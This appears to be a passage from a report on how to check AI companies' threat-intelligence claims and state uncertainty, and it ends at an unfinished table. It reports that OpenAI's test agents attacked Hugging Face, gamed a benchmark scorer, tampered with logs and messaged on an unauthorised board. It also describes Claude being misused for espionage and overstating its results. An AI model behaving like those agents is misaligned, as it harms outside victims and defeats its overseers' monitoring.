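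Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the accusations. NDTV Profit notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and that cheaper rivals could undercut it. The June letter asked Congress to penalise Chinese companies responsible for distillation and to close loopholes that let them obtain advanced chips. The February post argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more original than it is, and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports.

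Anthropic's position on copying is also awkward because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use (Music Business Worldwide). Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, describes the February accusation as part of a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. That debate is about whether distillation is wrong, not whether Moonshot or Alibaba did it.

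Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't make the accusations false. Some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing, such as the thousands of fraudulent accounts that got past its checks. It also risks ridicule or legal action if it is wrong about the large companies and particular products it named. Its interests probably influence what it emphasises and leaves out more than whether it reports traffic that never existed.

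### Combining the three claims

Someone who finds each claim convincing can still be too confident about the whole accusation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.9 probability that somebody coordinated the traffic. If somebody did, the analyst gives a 0.9 probability that the named company ran it. If both claims are true, the analyst gives a 0.8 probability that the outputs trained the named model. The probability that all three are true is:

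0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

The chance that all the claims are right is about 65%, so there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one is wrong. These figures are invented and don't describe any of the companies above. To be 90% sure of the whole accusation, the analyst would need to be about 96.5% sure of each claim.

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier claims are true. An analyst can't replace the third with the general probability that a Chinese company trained a model on Claude's outputs, because the evidence for the company's role may also be evidence about training. For example, the metadata might have led to the team that prepares training data.

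The probability that the model learned from Claude is higher than the 65% figure, because it could have done so in another way, as in SenseTime's case. If there is a 30% chance of this when the original accusation is wrong, the total probability is 0.648 + 0.352 × 0.3, or about 75%. The claim that the model copied Claude could therefore be right even if a report blamed the wrong company for the traffic.

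### Testing whether one model learned from another

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but they can test the models. If the developer has published a model, they should test a copy on their own computer. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, somebody who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service might receive answers from Claude. In that case, a close match between the two models' answers would show nothing about how Kimi was trained.

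The easiest test is to ask the model its name. Models sometimes give a rival's name, but this is weak evidence because the web has many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT, and any model's web training data may include them.

A better test compares how the two models tend to answer. The tester asks Claude and several other models the same few thousand questions, trains a classifier to recognise Claude's answers, and then runs it on the suspected model's answers. Shared mistakes are especially useful because there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Two models inventing the same nonexistent book title is more surprising than both knowing the capital of France.

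Public text can also make this test unreliable. People post Claude's answers on forums, in shared datasets and in code, where web crawlers collect them. A developer who has never had a Claude account may therefore have trained on many of Claude's outputs. A model can also pick up Claude's habits from a third model that learned from Claude, or because both developers trained on similar human-written text.

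The tester can partly allow for the influence of public text by comparing the suspect's new model with its older versions and with other companies' models. Suppose the classifier attributes 30% of the answers from the suspect's old model to Claude, and 50% of those from a model released after the alleged campaign. For a company that nobody has accused, the figure rises from 28% to 45% over the same period. Public text could then explain 17 of the suspect's 20 extra percentage points, leaving three that need another explanation.

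The comparison fails if the other company has also been distilling models in secret. This concern also applies to companies outside China. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI.

Outsiders could run a more specific test if Anthropic gave them some of the exchanges it attributes to a suspect. With a copy of the suspect's model, they could measure the probability that the model assigns to Claude's exact wording in those exchanges. They would compare this with the probability it assigns to new answers from the same version of Claude to similar questions, which nobody had previously received or posted. If the old answers are consistently more probable, the model was probably trained on them. A negative result would be less informative, because developers often rewrite material before using it for training.

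A provider can prepare a better test in advance. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise companies to vary the answers they give to suspected accounts. The provider could make some of those variations random. For example, it could choose 40 questions that each have two equally good answers, toss a coin to pick one answer to each, and give the suspected accounts only those answers. It would keep the list secret until the suspect released its next model.

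A model that had never seen those answers should match about 20 of the 40. The chance of matching 32 or more by luck is about one in 11,000. General similarity to Claude wouldn't raise the score, because the coin tosses are unrelated to how Claude normally answers.

The answers might still leak onto the web, especially if the suspected accounts belong to a reseller whose customers post them. The provider could check for this by giving ordinary customers a second set of 40 questions with its own coin tosses. If the suspect's model matches both sets equally well, it probably learned the answers from public text. If it matches only the first set, the answers probably came from the suspected accounts, though a reseller could have sold them to the developer.

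## Publishing evidence that outsiders can check

When Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying Claude, it held the only logs, sold the model and wrote the reports. OpenAI and Google are in the same position with their own models. Readers can't check such a report unless the company gives them a way to.

If the retailer claimed insurance for its stolen vouchers, a sensible insurer would ask to see the voucher log or send its own investigator. Readers of threat intelligence likewise need someone to check the evidence behind a report for them.

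### Five ways to let others check

Publishing indicators of compromise lets the most people check a threat report. In September 2026, Anthropic listed web domains, a network address and two app packages for a China-based studio whose dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. An app store or internet provider can search for these indicators without Anthropic's help.

Attackers also read published lists of file hashes and network addresses. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so a published hash might soon match nothing. Some criminals route their traffic through home internet connections, so a company that blocks a published address may block an uninvolved household. If only one informant could have known about a server, publishing its address reveals to the criminals who the informant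 is.

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving the indicators privately to security firms, other AI companies and governments. These recipients can search their own records for the indicators, and the attackers don't see the list. But the public learns only that somebody received the list, unless the recipients announce what they found. Recipients who depend on the company for future warnings may not want to contradict it.

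Victims can confirm that an attack succeeded or caused harm, and their records are separate from the provider's. Many would rather stay silent, and naming a victim without permission will make others less willing to talk. The provider can still report how many victims confirmed the attack, or ask a government agency to confirm it on the victims' behalf.

An outsider who reads the provider's logs can check what the attacker asked the model to do. But sharing logs is a serious privacy risk, because they contain other people's secrets. Among the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found working passwords from major Chinese companies and video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A reviewer could read a sample on the company's premises with the names removed, but the company would control what it contained. Reviewers would also learn how the company detects abuse.

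The strongest check is a second investigation by someone with separate evidence. Anthropic describes how GTG-20006 took over hotel wifi systems to infect guests' devices, and notes that Microsoft published its own report on the same method in July 2026. Confirmation is weaker evidence when the two teams have already worked together. In a case about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, the research group All Eyes on Wagner both gave Anthropic the original tip and confirmed the identities of the people involved. Second investigations are also slow, and victims may have to hand private data to two teams.

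### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, started the clearest public argument about proof in a provider's report. The attackers misused Claude against other organisations, but the same questions about evidence arise when somebody attacks a model.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had built a program that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Its operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

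According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The report names no victims, lists no indicators of compromise and doesn't identify the open-source hacking tools that Claude used.

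Some news outlets overstated or understated the claims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing breaches of at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as a victim. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the attack was ultimately prevented, which omits the handful of successes.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators and said existing defences could already detect the techniques. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. In a second post, which appears in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic had left out indicators to avoid being "called out". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

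The Stack quotes a security specialist called djnn, who said threat intelligence reports usually contain domains, file hashes, the senders and dates of phishing emails, the attackers' tools, and advice for defenders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

Other critics doubted the figure for AI's share of the work. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, asked why Claude would obey attackers 90% of the time when it frustrated everybody else. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

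Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said.

Klein's reply answers the complaint that defenders got nothing, at least for organisations with an agreement. A hospital without one still couldn't search its records for signs of the attack. The reply doesn't help readers who want to check the report, because the recipients didn't have to publish what they found.

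Beaumont's suspicion about Anthropic's motive is less well supported than his complaint. A company might withhold indicators because its evidence is poor, but it might also have good evidence and have promised the victims secrecy. Anthropic could have reduced the suspicion by saying in the report which indicators it had shared and with whom. It wrote only that it had notified authorities and partners and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate".

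The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published five weeks earlier about another group, UTA0388. Volexity included indicators and explained why it thought the group used language models, citing nonsensical decisions, the speed of the campaign and the variety of attacks. It also warned that no single clue was conclusive. Outsiders could check more of Volexity's report, even though Volexity had to infer the use of AI from the attacks and Anthropic had the prompts.

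### What indicators could have tested

| Claim | Could indicators test it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 organisations | Partly, because organisations could look for contact with its servers | The number of targets that found matching activity |
| A handful of break-ins succeeded | Partly, because a match shows contact but may not show entry | Confirmation from victims |
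| Existing defences can detect the techniques (Beaumont) | Largely, if the list named the tools | A test of common defences against those tools |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Partly, because analysts could compare its servers with those of known groups | The evidence that links the operators to a sponsor |
| AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | No | A sample of prompts, tool calls and human approvals |

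Even for the first two claims, indicators would have had limits. The group relied on common open-source tools, so a file hash from one of them would also match copies used by thousands of legitimate security testers. Two months had passed since Anthropic discovered the campaign, and the attackers had probably abandoned some servers. Those servers' addresses would still have helped a company search its records from September.

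Indicators can't show how many of the break-ins Claude reported were real. Anthropic says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers had Claude write summaries throughout the operation, and an investigator who counted successes from those summaries would get too many. Anthropic says it "validated" the handful of break-ins but doesn't explain how.

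### The 80 to 90% figure

A victim's log may show that somebody tried a stolen password, but not whether a person or a model chose it. Only records from Claude and the attackers' program could show that. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity.

Anthropic writes that the speed, several requests a second, "proves" an autonomous model was at work. Nobody could have typed each request at that rate, but an ordinary script can work that fast, so speed alone doesn't show who chose the steps. Anthropic also found that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which is better evidence that it was analysing stolen files.

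It isn't clear what the 80 to 90% figure is a percentage of. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical operations" and "all tactical work", while the shorter summary on its website applies it to "the campaign". The full report also gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. In both examples, the person's share of the total time was between about 1% and 14%.

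None of these measures seems to include the work of building the program that ran the attacks, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". Suppose Claude did 85 hours of work during the attacks, people did 15, and people had already spent 100 hours building the program. Claude would have done 85% of the work during the attacks but 42.5% of the work on the whole project.

Anthropic could have let an outsider check the narrower claim without publishing any prompts. A reviewer could pick 200 actions at random and decide whether Claude or a person had chosen each one. If Claude had chosen 170 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its share of all actions would be about 80 to 90%. Actions from the same session tend to be alike, so the reviewer would need to sample many sessions and perhaps more than 200 actions.

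That check wouldn't show how much Claude helped. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people. Because so few attacks succeeded, Ars Technica asked whether the group might have broken into more organisations with older methods. Little evidence supports either the estimate or the doubt, because nobody has compared this campaign with a similar one that didn't use AI.

### The attribution and its changing wording

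In its full report, Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives almost no evidence for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said that he couldn't reveal everything.

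Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model, since its maker could watch them. She suggested they might have wanted publicity. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the alternatives. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several other users with apparent links to Chinese state security who chose Claude. This isn't independent support, because it comes from the same company.

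Readers can also compare the versions of Anthropic's account:

| Version | How Anthropic describes those responsible |
|---|---|
| Website summary, 13 November 2025, edited the next day | "we assess with high confidence was a Chinese state-sponsored group" |
| Full report, November 2025 | "a Chinese state-sponsored group" |
| September 2026 report | "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" |

The first two versions differ in how they express certainty, so a journalist who read only the full report wouldn't have known that the attribution was a judgement. "Suspected" may mean that Anthropic became less sure, or it may be a matter of style, because the September report uses "suspected state-sponsored groups" as a general category. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It also seems to have renamed the group GTG-10002, with an extra zero, so a search for the old name would miss the new reference.

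Anthropic handled another correction better, adding a dated note with the old and new wording. It first wrote in its website summary that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which lowered the stated rate by a factor of hundreds. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests would take about 17 minutes, so the peak may have been short.

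Anthropic's full report also gives the lower request rate. The blog mbgsec reposted the report on 16 November, and the wording on the request rate and the attribution matches the copy on Anthropic's site. Copies like this let readers check whether a company has changed a document without announcing it.

### Which cases in the September 2026 report have indicators

Anthropic published many more indicators in September 2026, but not for every kind of case.

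| Kind of case | With indicators or similar lists | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | GTG-20006, GTG-50014, GTG-50020, GTG-50021, GTG-50029 | GTG-10007 |
| Influence operations | Seven of nine cases | The cases about Kenya and the United Arab Emirates |
| Surveillance and related work | GTG-30006, GTG-54009 and four Chinese cases | GTG-30004, GTG-30005, GTG-34007, GTG-50027 |
| Conventional weapons | None | All six cases |
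| Biology | None | All five cases |
| Dating apps | GTG-15001 | None |
| Distillation | None | All cases |

GTG-10007 is the hacking case most like GTG-1002. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators who targeted about 50 organisations, and says that two of the operators were undergraduates in Hunan. It gives a lot of detail about the operators but no addresses or hashes that a possible victim could search for.

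Anthropic also uses the word "indicators" for the state priorities, types of target, document templates and official vocabulary it lists for a Chinese operation that collected information on religious leaders. An analyst could use these to recognise similar documents, but a company couldn't use most of them to search its network.

The influence cases are easier to check because the results were public. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one advertising agency in France. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anyone with archived copies could confirm the timing and the similarity, but confirming that Claude wrote the articles requires Anthropic's logs.

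### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a third jointly with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Outsiders therefore learned much more about this attack than they had about GTG-1002.

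| Organisation | What it could examine | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, with help from outside forensic specialists | A technical account in July |
| OpenAI | Its own network and the agents' records | A disclosure on 21 July, a talk on 5 August and a 37-page report on 26 August |
| METR and Redwood Research | The agents' behaviour and reasoning, on OpenAI's premises | A joint 91-page report on 26 August |

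OpenAI (2026) also had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and to others. The check was useful, but it was not an independent report because CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI.

The best evidence that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the attack agreed is that both companies identified the same credentials from separate records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials after an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack.

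The four organisations had only two separate sets of evidence between them, because METR and Redwood published the same report, written by three people who relied on OpenAI's records. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had their own evidence of what the agents did at Hugging Face, but only OpenAI had evidence of what the agents wrote to each other.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also agreed that the agents weren't trying to do damage. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve their test, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's records are weaker evidence on this point, because a spy would also behave cautiously.

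### How METR judged the motive

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the agents behind the attack were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work. The first explanation had been that they were looking for ExploitGym's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that could already cheat on every problem had less need for the answers, but they still needed to know what the scorer would accept. Both motives could have been present, since about 700 agents took part in the attack.

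The team could also read the more than 70,000 messages that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a board OpenAI hadn't authorised. In a passage quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of the report, one agent refused to take part and guessed that another "might be trying to access hidden trajectories", meaning records of agents' work. This guess is a clue about motive, but it comes from only one agent.

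A model's written reasoning needs support from other evidence, because it may not describe what produced the model's behaviour. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed, so the team couldn't assume every transcript was genuine. The conclusion about motive is more convincing because the agents' actions and messages both support it.

### The limits of the outside investigation

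METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Even if all three had spent eight hours a day only reading messages, each would have had to read one about every seven seconds, so they must have relied on samples, searches or software for much of the material.

OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood Research's copy of the report gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators seem to have covered some earlier events. OpenAI could remove information before publication, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

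This statement is valuable because it comes from people who saw the missing material. noze adds that they worked without payment. They still depended on OpenAI for access, and the company might not give access again to a team that embarrassed it. The LessWrong reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The reader wanted outsiders to have the same access as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and full control over what they publish.

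The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further. METR says outsiders should examine the models, the safeguards and any attempts to deceive people, and find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. It thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a shorter first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

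OpenAI (2026) argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Outsiders can't test this claim with Hugging Face's records. They would have to run those safeguards on the agents' transcripts. They can't repeat the original test either, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff can use.

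OpenAI revised its account as the investigation continued. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists three additions: the models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, two other incidents were separate, and a model called Astra wasn't involved. He argues that such changes are acceptable if the company dates them and explains what it has learned, but that making them silently would be a failure.

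The comparison with GTG-1002 is a little unfair to Anthropic. Hugging Face already knew about the attack and was willing to describe it, so OpenAI didn't have to keep the victim's identity secret. Anthropic was writing about spies who might still have had access to government agencies. But Anthropic could have withheld the victims' names and still let an outsider read a sample of its logs, as OpenAI did.

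### A minimum evidence list

A public report should contain at least the following.

| What to publish | What the writers may withhold | How they could say so |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts of targets, attempts, successes and cases of harm | Victims' names | "Five companies suffered break-ins, and three confirmed this to us" |
| Dates of the attack, its discovery and each version of the report | Times that would identify a victim | "We give dates to the nearest week" |
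| Which records the writers saw, and what those records can't show | Methods of detection | "We saw prompts but not the victims' networks" |
| Traces that others can search for | Traces that would expose a victim or source | "We gave 40 more addresses to 12 organisations" |
| What each headline figure counts, and how the writers got it | Private prompts | "Two people classified 200 random actions" |
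| Evidence that the attack worked | Instructions that would let others repeat it | "We left out the prompt because it still works" |
| Reasons for naming a culprit, and the best alternative | Secret sources | "We would reach the same conclusion without the missing source" |
| Who checked the report, what they saw, who paid and who set the limits | Customers' data that the reviewers saw | "The company removed names but nothing that affects our findings" |
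| Every correction, with the old and new wording | Nothing | "Corrected on 14 November" |

The writers should also say when they have no evidence for an item. For example, if no outsider has checked the report, they can write "none" in that row. Readers can then tell whether the writers are withholding evidence or have none.

Anthropic's September report has two good examples of how to withhold information. In the dating-app case, Anthropic says it gave details of how the apps evaded review directly to Apple and Google, which could act on them. In the biology cases, it withholds the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, whom it doesn't claim meant harm, and that naming them could put them in danger. Readers can't check these cases, but they know what is missing and why.

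A company that withholds evidence can also put it in a file and print the file's hash in the report. If it later has to show the file to a court or an investigator, they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since publication. The hash doesn't show that the evidence was true, so this works best when an outsider has already examined the file.

A notice about withheld evidence can be short. The retailer with the voucher chatbot might write: "We have left out the text of the receipt because it still works on other chatbots. On 4 May we gave it to the company that makes the model. Readers can't repeat our test, but the voucher log below shows that the attack succeeded."

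## Stating uncertainty to readers

Readers who can't check the evidence depend on writers to say how sure they are of their conclusions. Many threat reports do this with phrases such as "we believe" or "we assess". *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, guidance from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, warns that such phrases can mislead because people interpret them differently. Government intelligence agencies have the same problem, and threat analysts have borrowed many of their methods.

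### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and analytic confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Suppose the retailer's voucher log for one day is missing, and someone asks whether a doctored receipt got a voucher that day. An analyst who has replayed the receipt 200 times on the same system and got 100 vouchers can put the probability at 50% with high confidence. An analyst who has only read about the receipt on a forum might also say 50%, for lack of a better estimate, but should have low confidence in it because almost any new evidence would change the figure.

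The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) requires US intelligence agencies to explain both how likely a judgment is and how confident they are in it. For likelihood, analysts choose from seven steps, each with two interchangeable terms and a percentage range. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, has a similar scale.

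| US terms | US range | Nearest UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
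| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst writes "it is likely, with low confidence, that the thief used a stolen key", some readers will think the low confidence cancels out the "likely". Questions from senior officials revealed confusion about sentences like this, according to a paper from the US National Intelligence University. The analyst should write two sentences instead: "It is likely (55–80%) that the thief used a stolen key. Our confidence in this judgement is low because we have seen only one of the company's two access logs."

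A writer can follow this rule and still leave out the likelihood, as Anthropic did when it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for GTG-1002 "with high confidence". Readers then have to guess whether the company meant 80% or 99%. Confidence levels are also less standard than likelihoods. According to NIU, all the guidance on setting them was based mainly on source quality, but some also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the chance of deception.

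The UK system defines confidence more fully. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would increase their confidence.

The US and UK likelihood scales don't quite match. A probability of 40% is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. The UK scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for exactly 50%. Other organisations differ more. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% to NATO and 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A threat report therefore needs to state which scale it uses.

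### Source grades and the STIX confidence field

Many analysts also grade individual pieces of information with the Admiralty system. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 6 ("truth cannot be judged") rates the credibility of what the source reported. A doubtful rumour might get B4 if it came from a security company with a good record. A story from an anonymous forum account would get F1 if it matched the victim's logs, because nobody can judge the account but other evidence confirms the story.

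*STIX v2.1* (OASIS, 2025), the standard format for exchanging threat data between computers, has room for only one confidence figure, an optional number from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is that the data are correct. OASIS, an industry standards body, provides tables for converting other scales to this one, but they cause several problems.

The Admiralty table converts only the number, so A1 and F1 both become 90. In a 2016 exchange about the format, forwarded by Keirstead (2016), Dave Cridland had objected that the Admiralty code couldn't be reduced to a single confidence score. The table for American probability terms doesn't match ICD 203, the directive that defines them. A claim judged 57% probable is "likely" under the directive, but a program using the OASIS table would display "roughly even chance".

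Converting a grade twice can make the evidence look better than it is. Suppose an analyst grades a report 2, "probably true", which becomes 70 in STIX. Some programs then replace the number with a word. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the manual for one such product, lists everything from 70 to 100 as "high". If another program uses the OASIS table to convert "high" back into a number, it gets 85. On the Admiralty scale, 85 means "confirmed by other sources", even though no other source has confirmed the report. Someone raised almost exactly this concern on the OASIS mailing list while the format was still in development.

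The single field also mixes likelihood with confidence. An analyst with excellent evidence that a claim is 50% probable has no obvious number to enter. Until the format separates likelihood from confidence, analysts can put the likelihood and the reasons for it in the object's written description.

### What readers think "likely" means

A scale is useful only if readers understand it as the writers intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the words alone or with one of three aids: a link to the official table, a pop-up with the percentages,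 or the percentages in brackets after the word.

Each answer's score measured how much the reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, that range would share 10 percentage points with the official range of 5–20%. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the answer would score 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this scoring was unfair to readers who gave narrow ranges. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, even though that whole range is within the official 55–80%. They reanalysed the data with a measure that gave such answers full marks.

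| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, reanalysis | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| A link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| A pop-up with the percentages | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| The percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets worked best on every measure. The link had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people who got the link clicked on it. Those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. A threat report that explains its terms only in an appendix will probably have the same problem.

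On average, readers interpreted the terms reasonably, taking "likely" to mean about 73% and "unlikely" about 29%. But individual readers disagreed, especially about "unlikely". A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes the same pattern in other research, where one person may understand "likely" as at least a 50% chance and another as at least 75%.

Participants in the experiment could simply copy the percentages in the brackets, so the results show that they received the message but not that they would make better decisions. The participants were also volunteers rather than security staff, and more than half lived in Australia. But Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar benefit with sentences about climate change. In that study, overlap rose from 18.5% with a link to 33.6% with brackets. It may have stayed low because the IPCC's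 categories overlap, so that "likely" includes "very likely".

*Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, by Mandel and Irwin, reports another experiment, with 1,202 people. Numbers alone and numbers with words both worked better than words alone, and adding words to numbers brought no further benefit.

### Numbers and false precision

Numbers also let people check an analyst's record. If an analyst calls 20 separate claims "very likely (80–95%)", 16 to 19 of them should turn out to be true. Nobody can check "may" or "could" this way, because those words fit any outcome.

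Vague words can also suit writers who want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose strategically between numbers and looser language when they had a reason to influence the reader. This is a good reason to ask a company for figures if it sells protection against the attacks it describes.

The main objection to stating probabilities as numbers is that a number can look more exact than the evidence allows. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. An analyst who writes that there is a 73% chance that a criminal read a stolen prompt seems to have calculated the figure. Readers may also repeat it long after they have forgotten that it was the analyst's opinion.

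From 2004 to 2011, one Canadian intelligence unit tried a compromise, described by Wintle and colleagues, in which analysts put a score out of ten after each probability term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because numbers, especially percentages, might suggest a scientific measurement, but they got used to the scores. Alan Barnes, who reported this, was promoting the scheme, so his account isn't an independent evaluation.

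A probability word with its range, as in "likely (55–80%)", works best in most threat reports. The range is wide enough to show that the figure is a judgement. Reports should give exact percentages only for counts, such as seven successes in 20 replays (35%).

Probability words may still be worth keeping, although they add little to readers' understanding of the probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. But a writer who uses words may recommend something by accident. "There is a chance that the key is still in use" encourages a reader to cancel the key, while "it is doubtful that the key is still in use" encourages them to leave it, even though both could describe a probability of 20%.

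### A separate judgement for each claim

It takes different evidence to show that someone attempted an attack, that it succeeded, that it caused harm and that a particular actor was responsible, so a report should give a separate likelihood and confidence for each of these claims. It should do the same for any claim about how common such attacks are.

Within each claim, the report should separate what the analysts observed in the records from what they inferred, as in the table for EchoLeak. It should also mark what they assumed, such as that nobody altered the log. ODNI asks analysts to state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong.

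A judgement should also be specific enough for events to contradict it. In its *Common Analytical Standards*, PHIA (2025) asks for a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe. For example, an analyst could write "It is likely (55–80%) that the same sender will email another employee by 31 August" instead of "AI assistants face a growing threat", which is so vague that it can hardly be wrong.

### Rewriting an overconfident report

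Suppose an engineering firm has an AI assistant that can read employees' email, search the firm's files and load web pages. A security company publishes this invented paragraph:

> Chinese hackers have breached an engineering firm by taking over its AI assistant. A poisoned email on 9 June let them steal confidential bid documents, which cost the firm a £2 million contract. Attacks like this are surging, with 12% of companies already hit.

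The paragraph makes at least six claims, all with the same certainty. The table lists the evidence for each claim and the likelihood and confidence that the evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
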